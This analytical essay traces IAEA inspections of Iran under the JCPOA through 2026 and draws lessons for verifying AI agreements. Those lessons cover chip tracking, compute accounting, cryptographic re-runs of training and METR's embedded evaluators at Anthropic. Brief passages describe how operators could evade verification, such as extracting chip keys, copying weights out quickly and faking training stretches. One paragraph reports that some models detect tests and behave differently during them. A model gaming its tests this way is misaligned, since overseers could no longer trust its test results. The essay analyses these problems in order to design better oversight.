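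Trump's officials were then pressing European governments to reimpose sanctions if Iran refused inspections of sensitive sites, and these denials made a refusal look likely. In a poll the Financial Tribune reported at about this time, 63% of Iranians still thought the IAEA could not check military sites. If the Iranian government had wanted to admit inspectors to a base, it would have had to tell most Iranians that they had been wrong about the deal from the beginning.

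## Did the inspections work, and did their results protect the deal?

On 16 January 2016 the IAEA reported that Iran had completed its first steps under the deal, which included shipping most of its enriched uranium to Russia and disabling the Arak reactor. The EU and the United States lifted their nuclear sanctions the same day. The agency then reported on Iran's compliance every three months.

### The record up to May 2018

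At declared sites, the inspections went much as the deal's supporters had predicted. By 2017 inspectors were spending about 3,000 days a year in Iran and had placed some 2,000 seals on material and equipment. They never found enrichment above 3.67% or a stockpile over the limit. In May 2018 Iran had about 124 kilograms of enriched uranium, below the agreement's limit of about 203.

Iran twice held more than the 130 tonnes of heavy water that the agreement estimated it needed. Some reactors that make plutonium need heavy water. Inspectors measured 130.9 tonnes in February 2016 and 130.1 in November, and each time Iran then sent the surplus abroad. An excess of less than 1% had no military use while the Arak reactor was out of action. Iran also denied that it was a breach, since the text gave 130 tonnes only as an estimate. Michael Singh had warned Congress that allies would overlook small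 violations, and the other powers did not penalize Iran for either excess. But the excesses were too small to show how governments would respond to serious cheating.

Outside experts could not check everything. The agency's reports were shorter than before the deal, and until February 2017 they didn't give the size of the uranium stockpile. In September 2016 David Albright's institute revealed that the Joint Commission had privately agreed to some exemptions, such as not counting small amounts of enriched uranium in waste towards the 300-kilogram stockpile limit. The participants published the decisions in December, and most were narrow technical rulings. But for most of the deal's first year, even an outside specialist could not have known exactly what counted towards the limit.

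The 24-day process, which caused much argument in 2015, seems never to have been used. No participant reported an access dispute reaching the Joint Commission. Amano said in March 2018 that his inspectors had been to every place they needed to visit. This may mean Iran cooperated well, or the agency asked for little that Iran would have refused. The agency doesn't publish a list of the places it visits, so the public could not tell which.

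### Military sites and Section T

In August 2017 Nikki Haley, the US ambassador to the UN, travelled to Vienna and pressed the IAEA about inspecting Iran's military sites. Iran's government spokesman said it would never allow such visits. IAEA officials said they needed a specific nuclear reason to visit a site and would not go to one to send a political message. They were following the rules in Section Q of the deal, and Haley gave no new public evidence about any particular base. As a result, nobody found out whether Iran would follow the deal's text or keep inspectors out, as it had told its own public it would.

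The Trump administration had a better case on Section T, the part of Annex I that bans work useful for designing a bomb. It covers computer models, multi-point detonators, certain high-speed cameras and X-ray equipment for studying explosions, and devices that use explosives to produce neutrons. Unlike other sections, Section T doesn't specify what Iran must declare or where inspectors may go.

Amano acknowledged in September 2017 that his tools for verifying Section T were limited, and he wanted the Joint Commission to clarify what the IAEA should do. Russia argued that the agency had no authority over the section. Haley answered that a promise nobody inspected was empty. In November the IAEA listed Section T among the commitments it was verifying, but did not explain how it was doing so.

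Albright and Olli Heinonen wanted Iran to declare equipment such as the high-speed cameras and let inspectors see where it was used. That might have worked for cameras and detonators, but would have done little about computer modelling. Two years after specialists had identified small weapons experiments as the system's weakest point, the parties could not agree on who should look for them.

### Why the United States left

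The Review Act required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying and that the sanctions relief was still justified. Donald Trump certified this twice in 2017 but declined to do so on 13 October. His secretary of state, Rex Tillerson, said the decision rested on the second condition, because the president thought Iran had received too much for what it gave up. Trump's own speech was less careful to separate the two conditions, and it cited the heavy water and accused Iran of intimidating inspectors.

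In January 2018 Trump gave European governments four months to help fix the agreement. He wanted immediate inspections at any site the IAEA asked to see, limits that never expired and kept Iran at least a year from a bomb, and restrictions on long-range missiles. By late April, American and European negotiators had reportedly settled most of the language on inspections and missiles but still disagreed about the expiry dates.

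Trump's own officials thought well of the monitoring. In February 2018 the director of national intelligence publicly assessed that Iran was complying, as Acton notes in *The Latest Iran Deal Ignores the Lessons of the Past* (2026). On 26 April Defense Secretary James Mattis told senators that he had read the agreement three times and found its verification "pretty robust", though he left open whether it was sufficient. His view did not sway Trump, even though Mattis was a retired general well known for his hostility to Iran's government, the sort of hawk whose endorsement Kreps and colleagues would expect to carry weight.

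Trump announced the withdrawal on 8 May. One reason he gave was that inspectors had no unqualified right to enter many important places, including military sites. This was true in the sense that inspectors had to give a reason for requesting access and might have to wait. He spent more of the speech on the expiring limits, Iran's missiles, its conduct in the Middle East and the money it had received.

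The Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) says that Trump withdrew "despite Iran's compliance". That is accurate, but compliance did not answer his main objections. Inspectors can establish that Iran has 124 kilograms of uranium, but not whether a limit of 203 kilograms is low enough or should last longer than 15 years. Critics who thought Iran would wait for the limits to expire could accept all the IAEA's reports and take them as support for their view.

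The IAEA's reports helped keep the other participants in the deal. Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China all stayed, and the European governments cited the agency's findings as a reason. But the United States threatened to punish foreign companies that traded with Iran, and those companies were more afraid of losing the American market than reassured by the inspectors. Iran therefore lost most of the economic benefit while the agency was still reporting that Iran had kept its commitments.

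### The archive and the warehouse

A week before the withdrawal, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented documents that Israeli agents had stolen from a Tehran warehouse in January. The documents, about 55,000 pages and 183 discs, described Iran's weapons programme before 2004 in far more detail than the IAEA had published, and included a plan for five warheads. Photographs that Albright's institute later released seemed to show the large explosives chamber inside the building at Parchin, where Iran had told Amano it had only ever stored chemicals.

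The documents broadly confirmed what the IAEA had concluded in 2015, and did not show that the work was continuing. Supporters said the deal relied on inspectors instead of Iran's word because Iran had lied in the past. But the archive contained leads to places that inspectors had never visited. Those leads make it hard to accept the Obama administration's assurance that it already knew enough about the old programme, and Albright's doubts look justified.

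At the UN on 27 September 2018, Netanyahu named another site, a warehouse at Turquzabad on the edge of Tehran, and urged the IAEA to go there before Iran emptied it. Amano answered that the agency did not take anyone's intelligence at face value. Commercial satellite images indicated that Iran had removed shipping containers and scraped the ground before inspectors took samples in February 2019. The samples still contained particles of processed uranium that Iran had not declared.

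The IAEA then asked in January 2020 to visit two other places, near Varamin and Marivan. Iran refused for seven months. With Lavizan-Shian, the Tehran site that Iran razed after 2003, these cases give a better idea of what a clean-up can achieve than anyone had in 2015:

| Site | What Iran removed | Inspectors took samples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavizan-Shian | Buildings and soil, 2003–04 | 2004 | No nuclear material |
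| Turquzabad | Containers and the surface of the ground, 2018 | February 2019 | Processed uranium |
| Varamin | Most of the buildings, 2004 | 2020 | Processed uranium |
| Marivan | Part of the site, 2019 | 2020 | Processed uranium, for which the IAEA later accepted a possible innocent explanation |

Ernest Moniz had told senators that uranium is very hard to clean up. Traces at Varamin strongly support this, as they remained 16 years after Iran demolished most of the buildings there. But the Lavizan-Shian case supports his critics. In May 2025 the IAEA concluded from other evidence that Iran had used undeclared uranium metal there in 2003. If so, Iran had done the kind of small-scale weapons work that worried Heinonen most, and a thorough clean-up had removed every trace the inspectors looked for.

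Turquzabad does not clearly support either side. Sampling there worked even after months of delay, so a 24-day wait would probably not have saved Iran from detection. But the IAEA believes that Iran used the warehouse from 2009 to 2018 to store nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment from the old programme. Inspectors were in Iran under the JCPOA for more than two of those years without knowing about the site. They went there because a foreign intelligence service found it, and James Acton and others had expected that inspectors would need such help. They also arrived too late to learn where the contents had gone, which supports Senator Chuck Schumer's doubts about how much such traces can reveal.

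Iran's seven-month refusal was the first open dispute of the kind Section Q was written for. The agency pursued it through the Additional Protocol and its own board. The Joint Commission could have done little by then, because the American withdrawal had left its Western members one vote short of overruling Iran.

### How the monitoring ended

Iran kept to the limits for a year after the American withdrawal. It then began to exceed them openly, arguing that the agreement let it stop meeting its commitments if the other side did. In July 2019 it passed the stockpile limit and the 3.67% enrichment limit, and inspectors confirmed both within days. By April 2021 it was enriching to 60%, a level that takes about 99% of the effort needed to produce weapon-grade uranium.

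In December 2020, after the assassination of the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the government to cut back inspections. On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the special JCPOA measures, ending after five years the access that Obama had called "permanent". The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, now argues that no new agreement should go ahead unless the protocol is legally binding.

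The agency could still inspect declared nuclear sites under the ordinary safeguards agreement, and it continued to do this well. During an unannounced visit to Fordow in January 2023, inspectors noticed that Iran had changed the connections between two cascades without telling the agency. Samples they took there included uranium particles enriched to 83.7%, which Iran attributed to an accidental fluctuation.

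But inspectors no longer monitored the ore, the rotors and the centrifuge workshops. For a time, cameras kept recording and Iran kept the footage. Then in June 2022, after the IAEA's board criticised Iran, it removed 27 cameras. The agency eventually said it had lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had made and could not reconstruct the record. Iran might therefore have been able to divert parts from its known workshops without needing a hidden supply chain.

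### The strikes and the return of sanctions

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, mainly because Iran had not explained the uranium at the undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day (Geo News, *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral*, 2026). The United States joined the attacks on 22 June, bombing Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

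Many Iranians concluded that the agency had given Israel its excuse. The timing made the finding look like a justification, but Netanyahu said he had ordered preparations for an attack the previous November. The agency's evidence concerned work that was mostly 20 years old. Its new head, Rafael Grossi, said days after the attack that he had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. The American director of national intelligence had testified in March that Iran was not building one, but Trump said he did not care when a reporter reminded him of this.

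More alarmingly, inspectors had established that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. If all of it was at that level, it contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for 11 bombs with perfect separation. The stock that the JCPOA permitted would have yielded a third of a bomb. Grossi estimated that Iran's stockpile was enough for ten bombs, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Someone could consider the stockpile dangerous and still doubt that bombing it was wise, since the strikes ended the inspectors' access to it.

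Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a new law in late June. It complained that the agency had failed to condemn the attacks, as Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports.

Britain, France and Germany started the snapback procedure on 28 August 2025. A Security Council resolution to continue the sanctions relief won only four votes, so no Western member needed to use its veto, and the old UN sanctions returned 30 days after the procedure began. Russia and China called this invalid. On 18 October, ten years after the deal took effect, Iran declared that all restrictions under the deal had ended. The procedure restored the sanctions as designed, but it was also supposed to deter Iran from breaking the limits, and Iran had been breaking them for six years.

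### The June 2026 memorandum

Washington and Tehran were negotiating again when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei. After a ceasefire in April, Trump and Iranian President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a 14-paragraph memorandum of understanding on 17 June that was meant to end the war and allow 60 days of talks on a final agreement.

The American and Iranian governments disagreed about inspections almost at once. Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, said that Iran would invite Grossi and let him bring American inspectors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Tehran to allow nuclear inspections by UN, US officials, Steve Witkoff says*. On 19 June Iran's Foreign Ministry dismissed reports of any such invitation, according to PressTV's *Iran rules out IAEA inspections of war-damaged nuclear sites* (2026). Four days later Trump wrote that Iran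 had accepted the "highest level" of inspections, to last for "Infinity". Sim (2026) reports in *Trump touts Iran inspection deal as Tehran disputes terms* that an Iranian ambassador had just told journalists that a working group would discuss the matter and had not yet met.

Anyone could read the text, which Iran Watch's *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) reproduces. It gives the IAEA one task, supervising the down-blending of Iran's enriched uranium, which means diluting it with less enriched material. The two sides had still to agree on a mechanism and schedule for this. In the meantime, Iran would "maintain the current status quo of its nuclear program". Negotiations on the nuclear paragraphs would begin only once the United States had started to lift its naval blockade, permit oil sales and release frozen funds.

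Grossi took the American side, at least partly. He said that nobody could comply with the agreement unless the agency had access, according to Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026). He was right that inspectors have to be on site to supervise down-blending. But the memorandum did not say when down-blending would start, so Iran's position that access to the bombed sites had to wait for a final agreement was a better reading of it. Even so, Iran already had a duty to admit inspectors under its safeguards agreement, which was still in force and which the memorandum did not suspend.

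Acton thought the drafting would wreck the agreement. He compared it to a 2003 accord in which Iran agreed to suspend "all uranium enrichment" activities. Iran thought it could still make centrifuge parts and uranium hexafluoride, the Europeans disagreed, and the accord collapsed within a year. Acton now asked whether Iran could dig out buried uranium and call it environmental protection. The memorandum did not define the status quo, so Iran could argue that this was allowed. An unnamed American official had said that people "shouldn't read too much into the language" because the understandings between the governments mattered more. Acton replied that Iran would almost certainly ignore any promise that was not written down.

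Richard Nephew, a former American negotiator with Iran, made a similar complaint in *What the Next Iran Deal Can Learn from the JPOA* (2026). He compared the 2026 text with the interim accord of November 2013, which he had helped negotiate. The interim accord covered fewer subjects and described in detail how Iran would cooperate with inspectors and dilute its most enriched uranium. In 2026 the administration told Americans that Iran had opened its whole programme to the IAEA, but the text they could then read contained no such commitment, though it was quite specific about the sanctions relief. Nephew did not think ambiguity was always a mistake. The 2013 negotiators had used it in a few places where it might help later talks, but they trusted each other a little more than the negotiators did in 2026.

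Both criticisms seem right about inspections. In April 2015 the two governments also gave conflicting accounts of a framework, but by July anyone could check their claims against a 159-page text. There was no equivalent text in 2026. A precise text can settle what a government has promised, but the JCPOA's did not stop Trump from leaving the deal in 2018.

The memorandum broke down over shipping. Its fifth paragraph was vague about who would control the Strait of Hormuz. Iran claimed authority over all traffic there and objected when American ships began escorting vessels along the Omani side (Takeyh, 2026, *Trump’s Iran Deal May Be Over*). Iran attacked commercial ships, the United States bombed Iran on 7 and 8 July, and Trump declared the memorandum "over", according to Xinhua's *Why U.S. finds itself in stalemate as 60-day peace deadline expires* (2026). Takeyh, an Iran specialist at the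 Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the nuclear issue would have been easier to resolve, because Iran had signalled that it might accept down-blending and inspectors. This is optimistic, since Iranian officials were denying any plan for access at the time.

MercoPress' *The Washington-Tehran memorandum expires without talks ever having opened* (2026) reports that the 60 days ran out on 17 August without the peace talks taking place. Davenport's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) explains that the delegations had met twice, in Switzerland and in Doha, but only to discuss carrying out the memorandum. After the first meeting, the American vice president, JD Vance, claimed good progress on nuclear matters, but Iran's spokesman said the two sides had not discussed details.

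### Locked out of the bombed sites

On 9 September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News gives Iran's failure to explain the old uranium traces as the reason. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) emphasises Iran's refusal to let inspectors into the bombed facilities. The board also asked Grossi to pass on its earlier resolutions, so the referral probably covered both. Russia and China voted against the referral, and either could veto new sanctions.

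Iran's ambassador told the board that the bombing had made safe access "materially impossible". The United States, Britain, France and Germany responded in November that Grossi himself knew of no technical obstacle, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Outsiders cannot inspect the rubble to judge who is right. Danger to inspectors could explain why Iran kept them out, but not why it also declined to tell the agency what had happened to its enriched uranium. Iran had another reason to stay silent, because the uranium might be a target for the next attack and many Iranian officials believed that whatever they told the IAEA would reach their enemies.

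In September Pezeshkian, who had defended the JCPOA as a member of parliament in 2015, said Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a wider agreement, but the safeguards agreement does not make inspections conditional on such an agreement. On 27 October Grossi repeated to the Security Council that access was Iran's legal obligation (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

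When the board met again on 19 November, Grossi told it that his inspectors had visited only one place in the previous quarter, the undamaged power reactor at Bushehr. He had said in June that their first job at the other sites would be to check whether the agency's seals were intact and whether any uranium was missing. By November, the figure of 440.9 kilograms was 17 months old.

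## What does the case imply for agreements on AI?

The IAEA's inspectors know what they are looking for in Iran because they measured the uranium before they lost track of it, but governments that want an agreement on artificial intelligence have not yet decided what to measure. A British minister told Parliament on 3 December 2026 that the prime minister had called for international agreement on four "guardrails" for AI, and that the government's AI Security Institute would publish details of new technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. In that answer, recorded in UK Parliament's *USA: Anthropic* (2026), he did not explain how one country would check that another was keeping to the guardrails.

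### From centrifuges to chips

In a training run, a developer uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust the billions of numbers, called weights, that make up an advanced AI model, until the model does its tasks well. The finished model is a computer file, which is easy to copy and hide, so most proposals for verification concentrate on the chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers three things governments might want to check about each other: where the AI chips are, whether a known group of chips is carrying out a training run above an agreed size, and whether the results of a safety test come from the right model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also covers rules on deployment. For example, a developer might have to test whether a model helps people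 build weapons of mass destruction before releasing it widely. The paper considers only work that uses thousands of chips for several months, so inspectors would leave smaller users alone.

Baker and colleagues divide the task much as the IAEA does. Inspectors would check that declared computing was what its owner said it was, and look for computing that nobody had declared. Most of the JCPOA's inspections have a rough counterpart:

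| Iran under the JCPOA | An AI agreement |
|---|---|
| Declared plants such as Natanz | Registered data centres |
| Undeclared sites | Hidden data centres, or scattered chips working together |
| Tracking of ore, rotors and bellows | Tracking of chips from the factory |
| Seals and online enrichment monitors | Chip logs, taps on network cables, power meters |
| Swipe samples | Re-running randomly chosen pieces of a training run |
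| Weapons experiments without uranium | Dangerous work that needs only a few chips |

The simplest way to locate chips is to visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start immediately if governments let them in. Alternatively, chips could report their own locations. Each would hold a secret key and use it to sign replies to messages from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so if a server receives a reply within 10 milliseconds of sending its message, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of it. An operator could delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem nearer without extracting the key and putting it in another device closer to the server. Chips probably need better protection against tampering before anyone can rely on this method.

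Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Baker and colleagues describe three technical approaches. Security features inside the chips could log their work, devices on the cables between chips could compare the traffic with what the operator had declared, or sensors could measure something physical, such as electricity use, to check whether the declared jobs account for all of it. Governments could also rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and their own intelligence agencies. These methods need little new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. A government may also refuse the interviews, as Khamenei did for Iran's nuclear scientists in May 2015.

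Suppose inspectors want to account for the computing time of a data centre with 100,000 chips, each of which manages 40% of a top speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Over 90 days the chips provide 216 million chip-hours. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes 10<sup>26</sup> operations as a standard threshold for extra scrutiny. A training run of that size would take about 69 million chip-hours. If inspectors confirm that declared work took up 95% of the time, the unexplained 5% is about 11 million chip-hours, too few for such a run. But seven data centres with the same gap would have enough between them. Scher and Thiergart expect developers to get better at spreading one run over many sites, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

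Much of this technology did not exist when these researchers wrote. Scher and Thiergart thought that the great majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research before they could be used. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but expected that cheats could get round the chip features and monitoring devices until researchers had made substantial progress. They also warned that verification could do harm by exposing secrets or concentrating power. A government that can monitor chips remotely may also be able to switch them off, so they suggested that several parties should have to approve switching off chips as a penalty. The JCPOA had a similar safeguard, since overruling Iran on access required five votes.

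### Finding chips that nobody declared

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret buildings. This looks promising because few companies make the chips. Belfield points out that each dual-use good on the nuclear suppliers' export list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. The JCPOA's negotiators took a similar approach when they arranged for inspectors to track uranium ore and centrifuge rotors.

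Tracking new chips would not account for those already sold. As with Iran's centrifuges, inspectors might never establish that the owners had declared every chip. A hidden chip would also leave less evidence than hidden uranium. Baker explains that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and emit radiation.

Even with that advantage, the IAEA's older inspections, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq nearly developed a bomb while under inspection, and the shock led governments to strengthen the system. Each of the strongest nuclear inspection systems followed a weaker one. Baker therefore recommends starting with limited AI inspections under rules that governments can extend quickly. However, governments might extend the rules only after a failure comparable to the one in Iraq.

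### What would a 24-day delay cost?

At Varamin, inspectors found uranium 16 years after Iran had demolished most of the buildings. An operator could copy an AI model out of a data centre in minutes. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so a connection of 10 gigabits a second could copy a model of that size in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. In 24 days, the same connection could carry nearly 2,600 copies. The operator could then erase the original, and the wipe samples that inspectors use to detect traces of uranium would not recover it.

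The 24-day delay would do less damage to an inspection of a large training run. If the run lasted 90 days, the delay would be about a quarter of it. An operator who stopped early could wipe the machines, but would still have to explain the building, the cooling equipment and the power supply. It would also be hard to move 100,000 chips quietly in three weeks. Inspectors could probably show that someone had run an undeclared data centre, but they might never learn what the model could do or where it had gone. Schumer had a similar worry about undeclared sites in Iran.

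Finding the copy would be much harder. A one-terabyte model fits in the memory of about 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and Baker and colleagues would monitor only groups of thousands of chips. Thirteen chips could not serve millions of customers or train a rival model, so the copy would be dangerous only if a model running on a small scale could do serious harm, for instance by helping someone design a weapon. Specialists disagreed on a similar question about small weapons experiments in Iran.

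For AI, recording devices that are already running would be more useful than a shorter deadline for giving inspectors access. The IAEA lost track of Iran's centrifuge production after Iran removed its cameras, and an hour without monitoring would be long enough to copy an AI model four times. An agreement could treat any interruption in monitoring as itself a violation, which is how Baker and colleagues suggest dealing with a state that refuses to cooperate. But equipment breaks down, so governments would need a quick way to tell whether a reported fault was real.

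They could also slow the copying. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting how much data can pass in and out of a group of chips, which would stop the group from joining a larger training run but let it send text to users. A strict limit would also hinder theft. If outgoing traffic were limited to about 4 megabits a second, copying one terabyte would take 24 days. That would still allow some 80,000 English words a second, enough for thousands of readers but not for a big commercial service. Guards would still have to search people for disks.

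### How a cryptographic check is opaque

Developers do not want inspectors to see their models, so researchers have looked for ways to check a training run without revealing much about it. In one approach, the developer saves the weights at intervals during training and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each saved file, which is a short number calculated from the file. The number changes if the file does, but nobody can work out the file's contents from it. Later the inspectors choose random stretches of the training run. The developer repeats them on a computer both sides trust, and the inspectors check whether the results match the fingerprints.

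Because the stretches are chosen at random, even a small number of checks can be quite effective. If a developer has faked 5% of the stretches, and every fake would fail when repeated, 60 checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one. In practice, honest work could fail a check because chips sometimes round numbers differently the second time. A check could also pass when it should not, since a developer might write code or choose data specifically to fool a partial re-run. Baker and colleagues list detecting such tricks among the problems researchers have yet to solve.

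People can follow an argument about a soil sample even if they can't settle it. A laboratory reports enriched uranium, Iran says the particles came in on second-hand equipment, and another laboratory can analyse a sample from the same place. A cryptographic check shows the public only a match or a mismatch and is meant to hide almost everything else. If a government disputed a mismatch, the argument would be about rounding errors, chip designs and the software on the trusted computer. Very few legislators could follow that argument, and photographs of the site wouldn't help them.

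In one respect, though, a cryptographic check is better than the arrangement at Parchin, where the procedure itself was secret. The check keeps the developer's data secret, but governments could publish the whole procedure and invite hostile experts to break it. If those experts spent a year attacking it without success, a voter who knows no cryptography could understand that.

Even the best check can only show that a developer followed a rule. Physicists could work out how far the JCPOA's limits left Iran from a bomb, but nobody can convert a number of computing operations into an amount of danger. Baker and colleagues leave open which technical rules would achieve their purpose.

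*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) draws a similar contrast with the INF Treaty. The treaty banned one Soviet missile but not another that looked identical from the outside, and inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. Trained experts could validate that measurement against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz think no comparable method can detect an AI system's harmful effects in advance. Some researchers study the inner workings of models, but so far their results would not convince AI experts in general.

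Safety tests have a further weakness, because some recent models can detect a test and behave differently during it. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, distinguishes this problem from commercial secrecy, which disclosure can fix. Publishing the Parchin arrangements would have told people who was taking the samples, but publishing a model's test results could mislead them if the model behaves well only when tested. Rost compared six ways of overseeing AI, including one based on the IAEA, and suggests that disclosure helps less as systems become more capable than their overseers. This is a hypothesis, since it rests on one person's ratings of the six.

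### Would an "IAEA for AI" have helped?

Miles Brundage, who worked on the 2025 study with Baker, supports an international AI inspectorate in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, which he wrote while bombs were falling on Iran. The inspectorate would need access to large data centres and the chip supply chain, and a reputation for caring only about the facts. Brundage thinks the IAEA arguably had both access and such a reputation, and that nobody really doubted its main conclusions about Iran, yet the bombing happened anyway. Inspectors could not tell governments what to do about a state that rejected the rules, or about a danger the rules did not cover.

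Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. It was easier to verify how much uranium Iran had enriched than whether its leaders had decided to build a weapon. He expects that inspectors could keep track of the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, but would find the top hundred much harder to track. They might also fail to notice that a company had disabled a safety feature to speed up research. The JCPOA aimed to keep Iran's breakout time at about a year. With AI, he says, some dangerous changes might take hours, minutes or even seconds, although the worst activities could take months.

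He rates the IAEA's reputation a little too highly, since many Iranians believed it spied on them. But his main point fits the record well. In 2025 governments broadly accepted the agency's figure for Iran's enriched uranium but disagreed about whether it justified an attack.

Belfield's version of the agency would give states a stronger incentive to cooperate, because only states with approved AI regulation could import the most advanced chips. This rule might also fix a fault in the JCPOA, which had no official penalty short of restoring every UN sanction. Suppliers could answer a small violation by delaying one shipment. But the threat would weaken if a state learned to make good chips itself.

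Many critics think nuclear precedents are a poor guide to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use these precedents and collects the main objections. AI has uses throughout the economy, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies play a large part in developing it, it changes quickly, and people disagree about how dangerous it is.

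Models are harder to detect than chips and large data centres, but AI's range of civilian uses matters more than the difficulty of detection. Iranian legislators feared that checks on dual-use equipment would let spies into ordinary factories. Nearly every site covered by an AI agreement could be an ordinary business, so inspectors should expect the same complaint far more often.

The most serious difference for public acceptance is probably that people disagree about whether advanced AI is dangerous. Americans argued about whether the JCPOA would stop an Iranian bomb, but few thought the bomb would be harmless. Someone who doubts that advanced AI is dangerous has little reason to accept the burden of inspections, even perfect ones.

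Hatz defends the analogy by arguing that differences can be instructive too. It is useful to know, for example, that a nuclear rule such as the 24-day limit on access disputes would not work for AI. Failures can also be useful precedents. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, apparently because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Today's leading AI powers could expect a similar response if they proposed rules that preserved their lead.

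### Evaluators who cannot publish their evidence

No international inspectors examine AI companies, but some now admit outside evaluators voluntarily. In October 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

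Under the terms quoted by Syzov (2026) on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of how it designs its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

Anthropic's terms give METR more freedom than it had a few months earlier at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. OpenAI had written in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it invited outside experts to test its models partly to build trust in its own evaluations. But when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the company's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. Anthropic's terms are also better than those at Parchin, because readers can at least learn that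 something is missing and whether the evaluator objects.

The public may still not learn much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, examines how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but it reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A table lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Earlier that year, METR had assessed a different risk at four companies, including Anthropic. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR could say that, apart from noted exceptions, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

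In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought that those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The fact that METR published this is some evidence that Anthropic did not dictate the review's conclusions.

Amano had defended secrecy as a promise to the states that gave him information. Anthropic instead said that the redacted information could help other developers move faster, in which case publishing it might increase the danger that METR was assessing. This is plausible, but secrecy also protects Anthropic's business, and the public cannot separate the two motives.

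British legislators soon raised the same problem that American senators had in 2015. A House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the full METR report. The company refused in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), accepting that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day, accepting that there was a case against publication but saying that the company could still show the committee the report in confidence (Byrne, 2026). He asked for a copy by 11 December.

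Byrne has the better argument unless Anthropic has good reason to expect a leak. Amano was protecting another party's information under rules he could not waive, but Anthropic would be disclosing its own information, so it can choose to let the committee read the report.

### Making inspections easier to accept

Iran's history suggests several ways governments could earn public acceptance, though each has difficulties. Officials could start by promising no more than the text provides. The promise of "anytime, anywhere" inspections gave opponents an easy target in 2015, and in 2026 Trump and Tehran contradicted each other about inspections within days of signing their memorandum. Anthropic has already left itself open to a similar charge of overpromising by comparing METR's team with the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the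 blogger SE Gyges argues that it is not, partly because Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. METR's evaluators work inside the company, as bank examiners do, but they don't have the same powers.

The strongest objection to candour is that some agreements may depend on vagueness. Iran's parliament could approve the JCPOA without openly crossing Khamenei's red line partly because ministers denied that inspectors could enter military bases. But being frank about a deal's weaknesses may lose less support than politicians fear. In the University of Maryland's survey, many voters who found the criticism of the 24-day provision convincing still recommended the deal. Negotiators might reasonably leave some political questions vague, but they should not leave the inspectors' right of entry vague, because the dispute will return as soon as inspectors ask to go in.

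Governments could also publish the rules for access, including the deadlines, the voting procedure and who handles the evidence. Published rules may help cheats, and Iran could learn from Section Q how long it could stall. This matters less with random checks, because a developer who knows that inspectors will repeat 60 stretches of a training run gains little without knowing which 60. Governments would have good reason, however, to keep the weak points of a particular sensor secret. People still made mistakes about the 24 days after Section Q was published, but anyone with the text could correct them.

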